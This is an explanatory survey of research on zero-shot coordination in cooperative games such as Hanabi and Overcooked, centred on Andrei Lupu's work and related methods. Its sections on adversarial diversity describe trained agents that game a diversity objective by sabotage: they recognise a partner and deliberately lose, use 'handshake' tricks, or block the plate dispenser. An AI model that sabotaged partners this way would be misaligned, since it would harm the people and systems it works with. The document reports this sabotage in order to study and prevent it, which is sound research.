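# Andrei Lupu's research on AI agents that coordinate with unfamiliar partners

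## Why agents trained with themselves fail with strangers

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building agents that cooperate at first meeting with partners they have never trained with. It arose in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error to earn a reward in a shared environment. Programs that learn together develop habits that suit one another, but many of these habits are arbitrary. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that have to avoid collisions. Some training runs produce robots that swerve left and others produce robots that swerve right, so robots from separate runs crash half the time when they meet.

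Andrei Lupu has published on this problem since 2021, from McGill University, Meta and Jakob Foerster's group at Oxford, whose recent work carries the name BOLD. According to dblp's page *Andrei Lupu*, his first coordination paper was *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, on training with varied partners. Two more papers followed in 2022, then *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* in 2023 and two test suites in 2025, *OvercookedV2* and the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. He also co-wrote *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), a study of language models, with Hayler, Chirra and others. He did not write the papers that introduced other-play and off-belief learning, the two methods on which much of this work builds.

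### Team games and the cross-play score

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). At each step, every player on a team sees only part of the current situation and chooses an action based on what that player has seen and done so far. The actions, together with chance, determine the next situation and a reward that the whole team shares, so the players have no conflict of interest. A policy is the rule that turns a player's history into an action, and a joint policy contains one such rule for each player.

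Most of the experiments use Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so they see their partner's hand but not their own. The team has to build up each colour in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared hint tokens. To give a hint, the player names a colour or rank and points out every matching card in their partner's hand. The team regains a token when a player discards a card or completes a colour with its 5. If a player plays a card out of order, the team loses one of its three lives. If it loses all three, the score is zero; otherwise the score is the number of cards played correctly, up to 25.

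Hints are scarce, so good players use them to convey more than their literal content. If two partners hint a colour only when the card is ready to be played, then "green" means "green, and play it". This convention is arbitrary, and the rules of Hanabi allow a great many others.

Self-play, the standard way to train such agents, has copies of one learner play every role and improves their joint policy until the team scores well. The same approach produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, where two players compete and all optimal policies do equally well against an optimal opponent. In team games, however, agents trained under two different optimal joint policies can be unable to work together, and self-play scores don't measure this.

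The cross-play score can. Take two joint policies A and B from separate training runs, and write J for the average reward of a team. One team seats A's first player with B's second, the other seats B's first player with A's second, and the score is the mean of the two:

XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ]

Both seatings count because the seats may involve different jobs. Agents can score much higher in self-play than in cross-play. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve Hanabi agents with a strong self-play method, the Simplified Action Decoder. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with themselves and 2.52 when playing with one another. In one pairing, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second".

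### Cat and Dog

A much smaller game isolates the difficulty. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced it, and Hayler and colleagues later had language models play both roles. Alice sees an animal, a cat or a dog with equal probability, but a wall blocks Bob's view. Alice can signal with a light without a penalty, remove the wall for a penalty of 5, or bail out, which ends the game with a reward of 1. Bob then guesses the animal, for +10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or bails out for 0.5.

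The light is enough for a perfect score, provided that both players read it in the same way. "On means cat" works, and so does "on means dog". The team's reward depends on the pairing:

| | Bob reads "on" as cat | Bob reads "on" as dog |
|---|---|---|
| Alice turns the light on for a cat | +10 | −10 |
| Alice turns the light on for a dog | −10 | +10 |
| Alice removes the wall | +5 | +5 |

In self-play both conventions earn 10, so a learner has no reason to prefer either. If half of all agents hold one and half the other, an Alice who signals meets a Bob who shares her convention half the time. Her average is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0, which is worse than bailing out. Removing the wall earns 10 − 5 = 5 with any Bob who acts sensibly on what he sees. If p is the probability Alice assigns to Bob sharing her convention, signalling is better than removing the wall only when 10p − 10(1 − p) > 5, or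 p > 0.75.

Self-play never finds the safe option because p is effectively 1 during training. When Hu and colleagues ran self-play ten times and paired the resulting agents, about half the pairs scored +10 and the rest scored −10.

### What the designers may agree on

In the zero-shot protocol, designers agree on a general training method before they know what task their agents will face. Each designer then receives the task and independently trains an agent on it. Finally, the agents play together with their policies fixed, which means they can still respond to what a partner does during the game, but they don't train any further. Hu and colleagues had in mind car makers whose autonomous vehicles meet in unfamiliar traffic every day, and asked what learning rule the makers should agree on if they can agree on nothing more specific.

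Ad hoc teamwork, which Peter Stone and colleagues proposed in 2010, is an older, similar-sounding problem. The task is to build a single agent that does well when it joins a team of unknown players, with no agreement on how those players came about. Hu and colleagues say that researchers in this tradition usually have the newcomer learn about its teammates during play. Treutlein and colleagues describe the aim as a best response to a distribution of teammates, and use a simple game to show how much the two problems can differ.

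In this game, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. A match on any of nine levers scores 1, and a match on the tenth scores 0.9. Self-play agents always settle on one of the nine, but which one is a matter of luck. An agent joining a population of them can do no better than pick among the nine, for an expected score of 1/9, or about 0.11. It would score nothing with the tenth lever, because no self-play agent ever pulls it. But if both designers are looking for a choice that the other can also arrive at, the tenth lever is the only one that stands out, and both agents score 0.9. The zero-shot answer is therefore a bad answer to the ad hoc problem, and vice versa. The zero-shot protocol gets its better result by making the strong assumption that the stranger's designer was solving the same problem.

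### Other-play: training under random relabelling

Other-play turns the reasoning about the levers into a training method. It starts from the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling its states, observations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In Hanabi, these are the 120 permutations of the five colours. In Cat and Dog, swapping the two animals along with Bob's two guesses is a symmetry.

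At the start of each training game, the algorithm draws a random relabelling for each player separately, so one player's red may be the other's blue. The players then play as usual, and the algorithm uses the result to improve the policy. Formally, it maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ, where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies and φ(π₂) is the second player's policy after relabelling.

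With random relabelling, a policy that depends on an arbitrary label fails during training, where the learner can correct it. In Cat and Dog, the convention "on means cat" is paired with "on means dog" half the time and averages 0, while removing the wall earns 5 under every relabelling. In the lever game, the nine equal levers are interchangeable, so partners can reliably coordinate only on the tenth.

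In Hanabi, other-play raised the cross-play score of the Simplified Action Decoder from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding an auxiliary task, in which the agents predicted which of their cards were playable, brought the score to 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it. Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club each play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The trial was small, and teams with the other-play agent still lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games, but the results suggested that compatibility between training runs is related to compatibility with people.

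Random relabelling removes only conventions that depend on specific labels. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Permuting the colours leaves this rule unchanged, and a new partner has no way to guess it.

Treutlein and colleagues found a deeper fault in other-play. They consider a game with two players, two levers and two rounds. A match scores 1, a mismatch scores −1, and after the first round each player sees what the other did. In the first round both can only pick at random. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their lever or both switching to the other one. Each plan averages 0.5, and each is optimal under other-play because swapping the levers' names leaves it unchanged. But if one player repeats and the other switches, a match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second, and the pair averages −0.5. The original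 argument that other-play is optimal assumed a unique best solution. Treutlein and colleagues think this may also explain why plain other-play still scored about 8 points lower in cross-play than in self-play in Hanabi.

To fix this, Treutlein and colleagues added a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains a number of other-play policies, up to 32 in the experiments, scores them with a function that all designers share, and keeps the one with the highest score. The function is a neural network with random weights generated from an agreed seed, and it takes game histories with the labels removed as input. Treutlein and colleagues proved that this method is optimal for the problem posed in the other-play paper, where designers share an algorithm but no labels. In both of their toy games, it brought cross-play performance close to the best possible value.

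They then argued against their own solution, on the grounds that an agreed random seed is itself an arbitrary convention, moved from the game into the training method, and that a problem statement that rewards such a trick is wrong. They proposed a stricter protocol in which designers may share high-level ideas but no code, parameters or seeds. They conceded that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and they did not formally define the stricter protocol.

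### Off-belief learning: discounting what actions imply

Off-belief learning instead aims to prevent conventions by blocking the inferences that players draw from a partner's actions. "On means cat" works only because Bob infers from the light what Alice must have seen. If he cannot make that inference, the convention cannot form, whether or not it breaks a symmetry.

The method starts from a policy, π₀, which is normally a player who acts completely at random, and trains a new policy, π₁. At each turn, the learner works out which hidden situations fit what the player has observed, assuming that π₀ made all the past moves. A random player is equally likely to turn on the light for a cat and for a dog, so the light is no evidence of either. The learner still uses what the rules reveal, so if a random player identifies a card as green, the learner knows it is green. It then picks the action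 with the best expected result, assuming that everyone will follow π₁ from then on.

In Cat and Dog, this Bob sees the light but still thinks a cat and a dog are equally likely. A guess is worth 0 to him on average, so he bails out for 0.5. Alice can foresee this, so she expects 0.5 from signalling, 1 from bailing out, and 5 from removing the wall, which lets Bob see the animal and name it. She therefore removes the wall. In an older approach, the cognitive hierarchy, each level of player responds to the level below, and the first level also treats Bob's future moves as random. Removing the wall would lower the reward by 5 without helping a Bob who guesses at random, so that Alice bails out.

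Hanabi has too many possible hands for an exact calculation, so Hu and colleagues trained a neural network on games played by π₀ to estimate a player's own hand from what the player has observed. During training, the program draws a hypothetical hand from this network, plays out the chosen action and the partner's reply in that hypothetical game, and learns from the resulting reward.

For a given π₀ and a fixed level of randomness in the choice of actions, the method has exactly one solution, so separate runs should arrive at the same policy. In Hanabi they nearly did, scoring 20.92 points in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play. Agents can therefore score close to 21 of 25 points without any convention. The remaining points require some inference from partners' actions, which the method reintroduces gradually. A second round of training replaces the random player with π₁, so the new policy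 is trained on the assumption that partners have shared useful facts and avoided bad moves. Each later round builds on the previous policy in the same way. The fourth level scored 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play, while other-play scored 21.77 in cross-play with the same network design.

The guarantee holds for turn-based games. In a one-step game with simultaneous moves, there are no past actions to reinterpret, so the method is just self-play. Approximation errors also build up from level to level, and even in Cat and Dog the higher levels began to differ between runs.

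*Off-Team Learning* (2022), which Lupu co-wrote with Cui, Hu and colleagues, trains the hand-estimating network and the policy partly on games that involve other policies, so that both remain reliable in positions their own style of play would seldom reach. *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination* (2022), which he co-wrote with Hu, Sokota and colleagues, is about moves that look like blunders under the players' shared habits, from which a partner can infer that something unusual must be true. Hanabi experts call one such play a finesse.

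### Learned symmetries and high entropy

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which may not be available for a large game. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) learn a broader list instead. A relabelling qualifies if it turns good policies into equally good ones, even if it does not preserve the rules of the game. Each designer trains several self-play policies, searches for relabellings that keep their scores high, and runs other-play with the best ones.

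Independent PPO, a standard learning algorithm, scored 4.02 in cross-play in Hanabi. Other-play raised this to 8.61 with all 120 colour permutations and to 21.64 with 11 learned transformations. The result was weaker in OvercookedV2, a simulated kitchen in which both players move at once. Cross-play rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play fell from 162 to 28, so the gap between them shrank mostly because the agents had become much worse with their own partners. The method also does not settle the choice between repeating and switching in the game with two levers, as its authors acknowledge.

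In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025), Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues then got a better Hanabi score without any special method. Many learning algorithms keep the learner exploring by adding a small bonus for entropy, which means spreading choices over many actions. Forkel and colleagues raised the weight of this bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 and, after training, had the agents always take their most probable action. In two-player Hanabi, the self-play score barely changed, from 24.51 to 24.48, while the cross-play score rose from 15.45 to 24.45, just above the 24.30 of off-team learning. With three players, the cross-play score rose from 3.57 to 24.28.

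Forkel and colleagues explain this with a proof that, when the bonus has more than some finite weight, learning from any starting point leads to the same joint policy, which respects every symmetry of the game. The proof covers an idealised learner that keeps a separate entry for each possible history and follows the exact gradient continuously. An earlier version of the theorem also covered learning in discrete steps from noisy estimates, which is closer to practice, but they found a mistake in that part and now offer it as a conjecture.

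A unique policy need not be a good one. Forkel and colleagues use a version of Cat and Dog in which either player can bail out for a reward of 1, and removing the wall reduces the reward by 8. The best compatible plan is still to remove the wall, which earns 10 − 8 = 2. But with a bonus large enough to prevent arbitrary signalling, Bob's choices in training are so random that he often guesses wrong even when he can see the animal. Alice therefore learns to bail out for 1 instead of removing the wall. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was weighted so heavily that the agents learned next to nothing.

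The finding casts doubt on earlier comparisons in Hanabi. Muglich and colleagues had reported a score of 4.02 for the same algorithm, independent PPO, so part of the advantage of the specialised methods may have come from poorly chosen settings for this baseline. The finding also leaves little room for improvement on the usual test, which pairs runs of the same code that differ only in their random seeds. The stricter protocol of Treutlein and colleagues would not allow designers to share that code, and agents from separate implementations or different algorithms are a harder test. Forkel and colleagues moved towards this harder test by pairing agents trained with different entropy weights, which played almost perfectly together as long as both weights were high and close to each other.

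## Producing diverse partners for training and for testing

Other-play and off-belief learning keep arbitrary conventions out of an agent's training. Another approach is to let conventions form and train the agent with partners that follow many different ones. In *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021) point out that an agent trained by self-play encounters only the situations that it and its copies create. It plays well only in those situations, and a new partner soon leads it into others.

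Lupu and colleagues' method, TrajeDi, trains a population of policies in self-play, along with one extra policy that has to score well with every member. This extra policy, the common best response, is the agent that is later paired with unfamiliar partners. Since the members of the population may all settle on the same solution, the method also rewards differences between them.

### The TrajeDi loss

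For a population of n policies π₁ to πₙ and a best response BR, training minimises

L = −[ Σᵢ J(BR, πᵢ) + Σᵢ J(πᵢ, πᵢ) + J(BR, BR) + α · JSD_γ(π₁, …, πₙ) ]

Here J(BR, πᵢ) is the best response's average score with member i, and J(πᵢ, πᵢ) is that member's self-play score, included to keep the population competent. J(BR, BR) is the best response's score with itself, which matters because in zero-shot coordination the unfamiliar partner is another designer's best response. The last term is the diversity bonus, weighted by α.

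For each step t of a game that πᵢ has played, δᵢ,ₜ is the product of the probabilities that πᵢ gives to the actions in that game, with the probability of an action s steps away from t raised to the power γˢ so that distant actions count for less. Averaging the same quantity over all members of the population gives δₜ. The bonus is log(δᵢ,ₜ / δₜ), averaged over steps, games and policies. It is large when the other members would have been unlikely to act as πᵢ did.

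The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 1, every action counts fully at every step, and the bonus equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence over whole trajectories. This divergence is a standard measure of how much several probability distributions differ. When γ is 0, only the action at step t counts, so the bonus compares behaviour one step at a time.

Suppose two deterministic policies play a game of 100 steps and differ in a single harmless action. Neither ever produces the other's trajectory, so with γ = 1 the bonus is log 2, the maximum for two policies. With γ = 0, only one step in 100 contributes, and the bonus is log 2 / 100. Lupu and colleagues introduced the discount because, in games with many nearly identical solutions, trivial differences could otherwise bring the bonus to its maximum.

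### A matrix game with one safe column

Lupu and colleagues tested the method on a one-step game in which one player picks a row and the other a column, each from 1 to 10. The players score 1 if they pick column 1 and either row 1 or row 2. If both numbers are from 3 to 10, the players score 1 when the numbers match and 0.02 when they differ by one. All other combinations score 0.

This gives ten optimal pairs, and self-play can settle on any of them. If separately trained agents are spread evenly over these pairs, a row player from one run and a column player from another both use column 1 solutions with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They match on one of the other eight with probability 8 × 0.01 = 0.08, and near misses add 0.0028. The average is about 0.12.

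The loss favours column 1 only when all its terms work together, as three possible populations of two policies show:

| The two policies play | Best response with both | Their self-play | Best response with itself | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 5, column 5 (both) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 5, column 5; row 8, column 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | α log 2 |
| Row 1, column 1; row 2, column 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | α log 2 |

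Without the bonus, the first population is as good as the third, so training can settle on an arbitrary match. The bonus makes the third population the best because it is the only one in which two policies differ and the same partner suits both.

Lupu and colleagues trained 50 such populations and found that their best responses scored 1 in cross-play as well as in self-play. They also trained 50 best responses to populations without the bonus and 50 individual self-play agents. Both groups did only slightly better than chance in cross-play, and using a population without the bonus gave no significant improvement over training individual agents in self-play.

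A longer version of the paper by Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) added experiments in Hanabi. It reports that a best response to a pool trained with the TrajeDi bonus again had better cross-play than both individually trained agents and a best response to a plain pool. On their conference poster, individual other-play agents scored 24.24 in self-play and 23.65 in cross-play. A best response to a plain pool of other-play agents scored 24.17 in self-play and 23.66 in cross-play, and a best response to a pool with the TrajeDi bonus scored 24.22 and 24.09.

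The gap between self-play and cross-play scores started at only 0.6 points, and the bonus closed most of it. Forkel and colleagues later got a higher cross-play score with a larger entropy bonus and no population.

Researchers still build on TrajeDi. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) trains a separate TrajeDi population for each of several reward shapings (extra rewards for intermediate steps). The resulting best responses then vote on each action.

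### Superficial differences

Two partners can behave differently and still require the same response. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, call such differences superficial. In one of their games, two agents on a 5-by-5 grid earn a reward by standing on the same corner. Partners who take different routes to the same corner have diverse trajectories, but an agent trained with them learns only to go to that corner.

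Rahman and colleagues propose a measure based on scores instead, called BRDiv. They train each partner i together with its own best response, and write Cᵢⱼ for the score of partner i with the best response to partner j. Training then maximises

Σᵢ Cᵢᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ [ (Cᵢᵢ − Cᵢⱼ) + (Cᵢᵢ − Cⱼᵢ) ]

Each best response should work well with its own partner and badly with all the others. Partners who walk to the same corner by different routes gain nothing from the second sum, because the same response works well with all of them.

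The experiments compared BRDiv with TrajeDi at five values of γ, with a method that rewards partners for being distinguishable, and with partners trained independently. An ad hoc learner trained with each set of partners and then played with new ones. BRDiv gave significantly better overall results in the corner game and in a foraging game, where two agents must work together to collect three objects in any order. When the new partners followed hand-written rules, the learner's score correlated with the diversity of its training partners, as measured by the quantity BRDiv optimises, at 0.77 in the corner game and 0.80 in the foraging game. Tuning γ was less effective than optimising that quantity directly.

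BRDiv did worse than the baselines in a cooking game where the hand-written partners could do only part of the job, because its training partners are all competent.

### Why rewarding low cross-play teaches sabotage

A pool of test partners is informative only if its members are skilled and really differ. To build such partners, Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, set out to train a strong new agent whose conventions clash with those of an existing agent, which they call the repulser. They encountered the problem that a low score between two agents may mean either that their conventions clash or that one of them is losing on purpose.

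Cui and colleagues' simple baseline plays three quarters of its training games with itself and a quarter with the repulser, where it receives the negative of the usual reward. It scores about 23.9 in self-play and practically zero with the repulser. Those scores fully meet the goal, but the agents get them by recognising their partner and then deliberately losing. Cui and colleagues counted how often an agent played a card that it knew from hints to be unplayable. With four different repulsers, the baseline agents did this between 1.14 and 2.36 times per game. The lowest figure is for a repulser that mostly hints colours. Colour hints seldom prove that a card is unplayable, so the count missed blind plays of unhinted cards.

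The baseline agents also made bad plays with partners they hadn't trained with, averaging 1.57 per game. An agent that has to cooperate with these baseline agents can't learn anything useful about unfamiliar conventions.

Cui and colleagues' own method, ADVERSITY, removes the cue that sabotage depends on. It builds on off-belief learning, which learns from imagined continuations of the game. At each turn, the new agent chooses an action, and the program draws one of two kinds of continuation at random:

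- With probability λ, it samples the hidden cards as if the repulser had made every past move, lets the repulser reply, and negates the reward.
- Otherwise, it samples them as if an earlier version of the new agent had made those moves, lets the new agent reply to itself, and keeps the reward positive.

The real game continues undisturbed. The agent sees the same history in both cases, so it must choose an action without knowing which partner will respond. Suppose a pointless play loses the team c points with any partner. At the starting value of λ = 0.25, that play is worth −0.75c + 0.25c = −0.5c, so the agent learns to avoid it. In the baseline, an agent that has recognised the repulser gets the full +c for it. A hint that the agent's own copy understands and the repulser misreads increases the agent's reward in both kinds of continuation, which is the incompatibility the method is meant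 to find.

Training has seven levels, each based on the beliefs of the level below, as in off-belief learning. λ falls by 0.08 per level until it reaches zero at the fifth, so the last levels only improve the agent's play within the style it has found. The finished agents made 0.10 or fewer knowingly bad plays per game with their repulsers, close to the 0.057 of an off-belief agent playing with itself. They also did well with some unfamiliar partners. An adversary of Rank Bot, which favours rank hints, scored 19.76 with the colour-hinting agent and 20.39 with the off-belief agent. The corresponding baseline agent scored about 1 or less with both.

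Cui and colleagues trained three adversaries for each repulser, in separate runs. If the method is reliable, the three should also be able to play with one another:

| Repulser | Self-play | With the repulser | Between separate runs | Between runs of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot (favours rank hints) | 24.22 | 1.94 | 24.09 | 0.64 |
| Colour Bot (favours colour hints) | 24.03 | 2.98 | 10.93 | 1.36 |
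| Clone Bot (imitates human players) | 23.94 | 7.48 | 21.38 | 6.22 |
| Off-belief agent | 24.11 | 9.07 | 8.33 | 3.39 |

Rank Bot's adversaries all learned to mark playable cards with colour hints, and they agreed almost perfectly with each other. The results for the off-belief agent are much weaker. Its three adversaries scored 1.67, 5.53 and 20.00 with it, so the third hardly clashed with it, a failure that the averages hide. The off-belief agent has few arbitrary conventions to oppose, which may leave many ways to differ from it without making any one the obvious choice.

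The method also requires a lot of computation. Every level needs its own policy and its own network for guessing hidden cards. Each agent trains for three million gradient steps, and a single policy learns from 6,400 games running in parallel. Cui and colleagues lacked the hardware to train all seven levels at once, so they split them into two batches. They name the amount of computation as the main limitation because it makes a large pool of such partners hard to produce.

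### Sabotage in games without hidden information

ADVERSITY works by reinterpreting what the players can't see, so it doesn't help in games where they can see everything. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, describe sabotage in one such game, the cooking game Overcooked. In what they call a handshake, one agent puts a plate in an odd place. Its usual partner picks the plate up, but a stranger leaves it there, and the agent then stops cooperating.

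Their remedy, mixed-play, starts some training games with a stretch of random length in which each action comes from either self-play or play with another agent. The rest of the game is ordinary self-play with positive rewards. An agent that sees a failed handshake may therefore still earn a reward by cooperating.

They tested this on a line of five spaces, where two players score by landing on the same space and incur a large penalty for stepping off the line. Without mixed-play, a player stepped off in 16 per cent of the games between different conventions. With a moderate weight on mixed-play, players no longer stepped off, and the agents scored a perfect 2.0 in self-play. At a higher weight, the new convention was identical to the old one in 24 per cent of games, so mixed-play had begun to reduce the diversity it was meant to protect.

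Sarkar and colleagues then trained Overcooked agents with different sets of partners and had 25 people play with them. The kind of diversity in training also made a large difference with human partners. Agents trained with partners from the full method, CoMeDi, averaged a score equivalent to 3.68 deliveries, compared with 2.48 when the method omitted mixed-play and 2.24 when the partners merely chose different actions. A self-play agent scored 2.08.

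Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, argue that hiding the partner's identity can't prevent sabotage in general. Their example is a one-step game in which there is nothing to observe:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The natural pair of conventions is (A, C) and (B, E). Each scores 1 with itself, and mixed teams score 0. D is worse than C whatever the row player does. If the column player in the first convention switches from C to D, its team's self-play score falls only from 1 to 0.9, but its score with a partner who plays B falls from 0 to −1. With weights of 0.75 on self-play and 0.25 on low cross-play, the objective is 0.75 for C and 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.925 for D. The agent therefore chooses the worse action, even though it doesn't know who its partner is.

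The argument shows that being unable to tell its own partner from a stranger stops an agent from sabotaging only where sabotage would lose about as much reward with its partner as with a stranger. It doesn't show that the Hanabi agents of Cui and colleagues sabotage their partners. Those agents' measured rate of sabotage was low, and their last three levels give no reward for harming anyone. Lauffer and colleagues ran CoMeDi and a version of adversarial diversity without belief switching.

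In those experiments, however, the agents clearly sabotaged their partners. In a small Overcooked kitchen called the cramped room, CoMeDi agents scored 220 in self-play and 2 in cross-play, and the plain version scored 240 and 1.25. Videos show the agents standing in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner can't finish a dish.

Lauffer and colleagues instead require every agent to be rational, meaning its policy must be a best response to at least one possible partner. This rules out D, which is never a best response. To enforce the rule, their algorithm gives each agent a training partner called a manipulator. The agent is trained only to score well, mostly with its manipulator and to a small extent with the other agents. The manipulator pursues the diversity objective by taking into account how its play will change what the agent learns. The algorithm discards the manipulators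 after training.

With this change, agents in the cramped room scored 240 in both self-play and cross-play. Apparently, the layout has almost no incompatible conventions, and the earlier methods scored low only because of sabotage. In another layout, where one player has to pass onions to the other, the new agents worked almost perfectly with partners from every method when they received the onions. Self-play agents trained with entropy weights of 0.01 and 0.05 failed completely with each other in that layout, which limits how far the good results from high entropy in Hanabi generalize.

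The method takes about three times as long to train as plain adversarial diversity. Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that it converges to rational policies, and they tested it only on reduced versions of Hanabi, with three or four colours and ranks.

### Does more diversity help?

*PopGen* (2026) offers recent evidence that training with diverse partners helps agents coordinate with new ones. It measures semantic diversity in Overcooked, which is meant to ignore trivial variation, and finds that this diversity rises with the size of the training population. Agents trained on larger populations also did better with new partners, with a gain of 34 per cent when the fourth member was added. But size and diversity increased together, so the gain may partly reflect the larger number of partners.

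Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, found the opposite with a different kind of diversity. They generated partners with quality-diversity algorithms, which search for good solutions that behave differently. This produced the most behaviourally diverse population in their Overcooked comparison, but the agent trained on it coordinated worse with unfamiliar partners. None of the several diversity measures they then tried was a good indicator of how well an agent would coordinate.

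Hedayatian and colleagues explain this by theory of mind, which is reasoning about what another agent believes, wants or will do. An agent trained with a population of partners can pick up some of this ability without explicit instruction, and they found that populations that made it easier to learn were more useful than populations with more varied behaviour. On this account, a designer should choose training partners whose actions help the agent predict what they will do next.

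## Testing an agent with other programs and with people

A high cross-play score between runs of the same code shows that an agent's conventions no longer depend on chance, but agents might still be incompatible if two designers filled in the details of the same method differently. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether such details matter for other-play.

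Wolski and colleagues built 22 versions of other-play for the card game Yokai and trained each with eight seeds. The versions differed in the type of neural network, the entropy weight, the learning-rate schedule, the discount factor and other settings that two programmers might choose differently. They discarded eleven versions with self-play scores below 5, because a low score with an incompetent agent isn't evidence of clashing conventions. Among the remaining eleven, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within the margin of error.

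Discarding the weak versions seems fair, since any designer can measure an agent's self-play performance before pairing it with an unfamiliar partner. However, one team made all 22 versions by changing the settings of the same learning algorithm, independent PPO. Separate teams working from a written description could differ in more basic ways, such as the list of symmetries they give the algorithm. Wolski and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one game, one learning algorithm and one zero-shot method, and that off-belief learning might behave differently.

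### Partners trained by other methods

A harder test pairs agents trained by different methods. In *Any-Play*, Lucas and Allen (2022) collected 128 Hanabi agents from nine training methods and had each pair play 2,500 games. They use the term "inter-algorithm cross-play" for an agent's average score with agents from the other methods. They also measured how agents did with partners from three methods that aren't designed for play with strangers. The table shows four of the nine methods, three of which build on the Simplified Action Decoder with its auxiliary task (SAD+AUX).

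| Method | Self-play | Same method, separate runs | All other methods | Three methods not built for strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD+AUX | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD+AUX with other-play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD+AUX with Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

Other-play made SAD+AUX agents more compatible with one another but no more compatible with other partners. Agents trained with off-belief learning worked perfectly together but nearly always failed with agents trained by methods not designed for unfamiliar partners.

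Any-Play, Lucas and Allen's own method, trains one agent to play in many styles and another to adapt to them. At the start of each game, the first agent receives a random number, from 1 to 16 or from 1 to 64 depending on the network. The second agent has to guess the number from its partner's play, and both get a bonus when the guess is good. This teaches the first agent to play in a recognisable style for each number. Only the second agent takes part in the tests. The method can be sensitive to the number of styles. In Cat and Dog, all ten training runs produced the safe plan of removing the wall when there were four styles, which matches the number of actions open to Alice. With two, three, five or six styles, some pairs still failed.

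The averages depend heavily on which agents are in the pool. By Lucas and Allen's count, 98 of the 128 agents used some form of the Simplified Action Decoder, and only five came from off-belief learning, which doesn't use it. An agent that works well with those 98 therefore has an advantage, and Lucas and Allen warn against comparing scores from different pools.

A defender of zero-shot coordination could also reply that its designers agree on a method in advance. Wolski and colleagues adopt this definition, which excludes partners built with other methods. An off-belief agent should then be judged by how it plays with other off-belief agents, and it does extremely well with them. The reply is correct about the definition, but it limits what a high cross-play score can show. Car makers that had agreed on a training method could rely on the score when their vehicles met each other, but not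 when one met a human driver.

How well an agent plays with agents trained by other methods may also depend on how it represents the game. Hanabi programs usually receive the state of the game as a long string of bits and choose from a fixed list of actions. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) instead describes the situation and each possible action in words. In its agent, R3D2, a small language model turns these descriptions into numbers, and the rest of the network uses them to estimate the value of each action. R3D2 trains by ordinary self-play.

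In two-player games, R3D2 agents from separate runs scored about as well together as they did with themselves. R3D2 also did better with off-belief agents than self-play and other-play agents did, and better with self-play and other-play agents than off-belief agents did. Sudhakar and colleagues explain that two situations that differ only in colour have almost the same description, so the network treats them alike without any random relabelling. But an agent that read the descriptions and still chose from the usual fixed list of actions was less compatible with separately trained copies.

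The comparison used three seeds per method, and the other-play agents were unusually incompatible with one another. Sudhakar and colleagues suspect that some of those runs had not learned to use the symmetries. R3D2 is therefore good evidence that self-play can produce compatible agents, but weaker evidence that self-play is better than other-play at its best.

### What Overcooked measures

Two agents can score poorly in cross-play even when their conventions are compatible. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), which Lupu co-wrote, illustrates this with a variant of Cat and Dog. Alice presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. The number is always odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can work out the answer whichever button she chooses. But Bobs trained by self-play failed with new Alices because they had never seen most of the bulbs light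 up. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with everyone.

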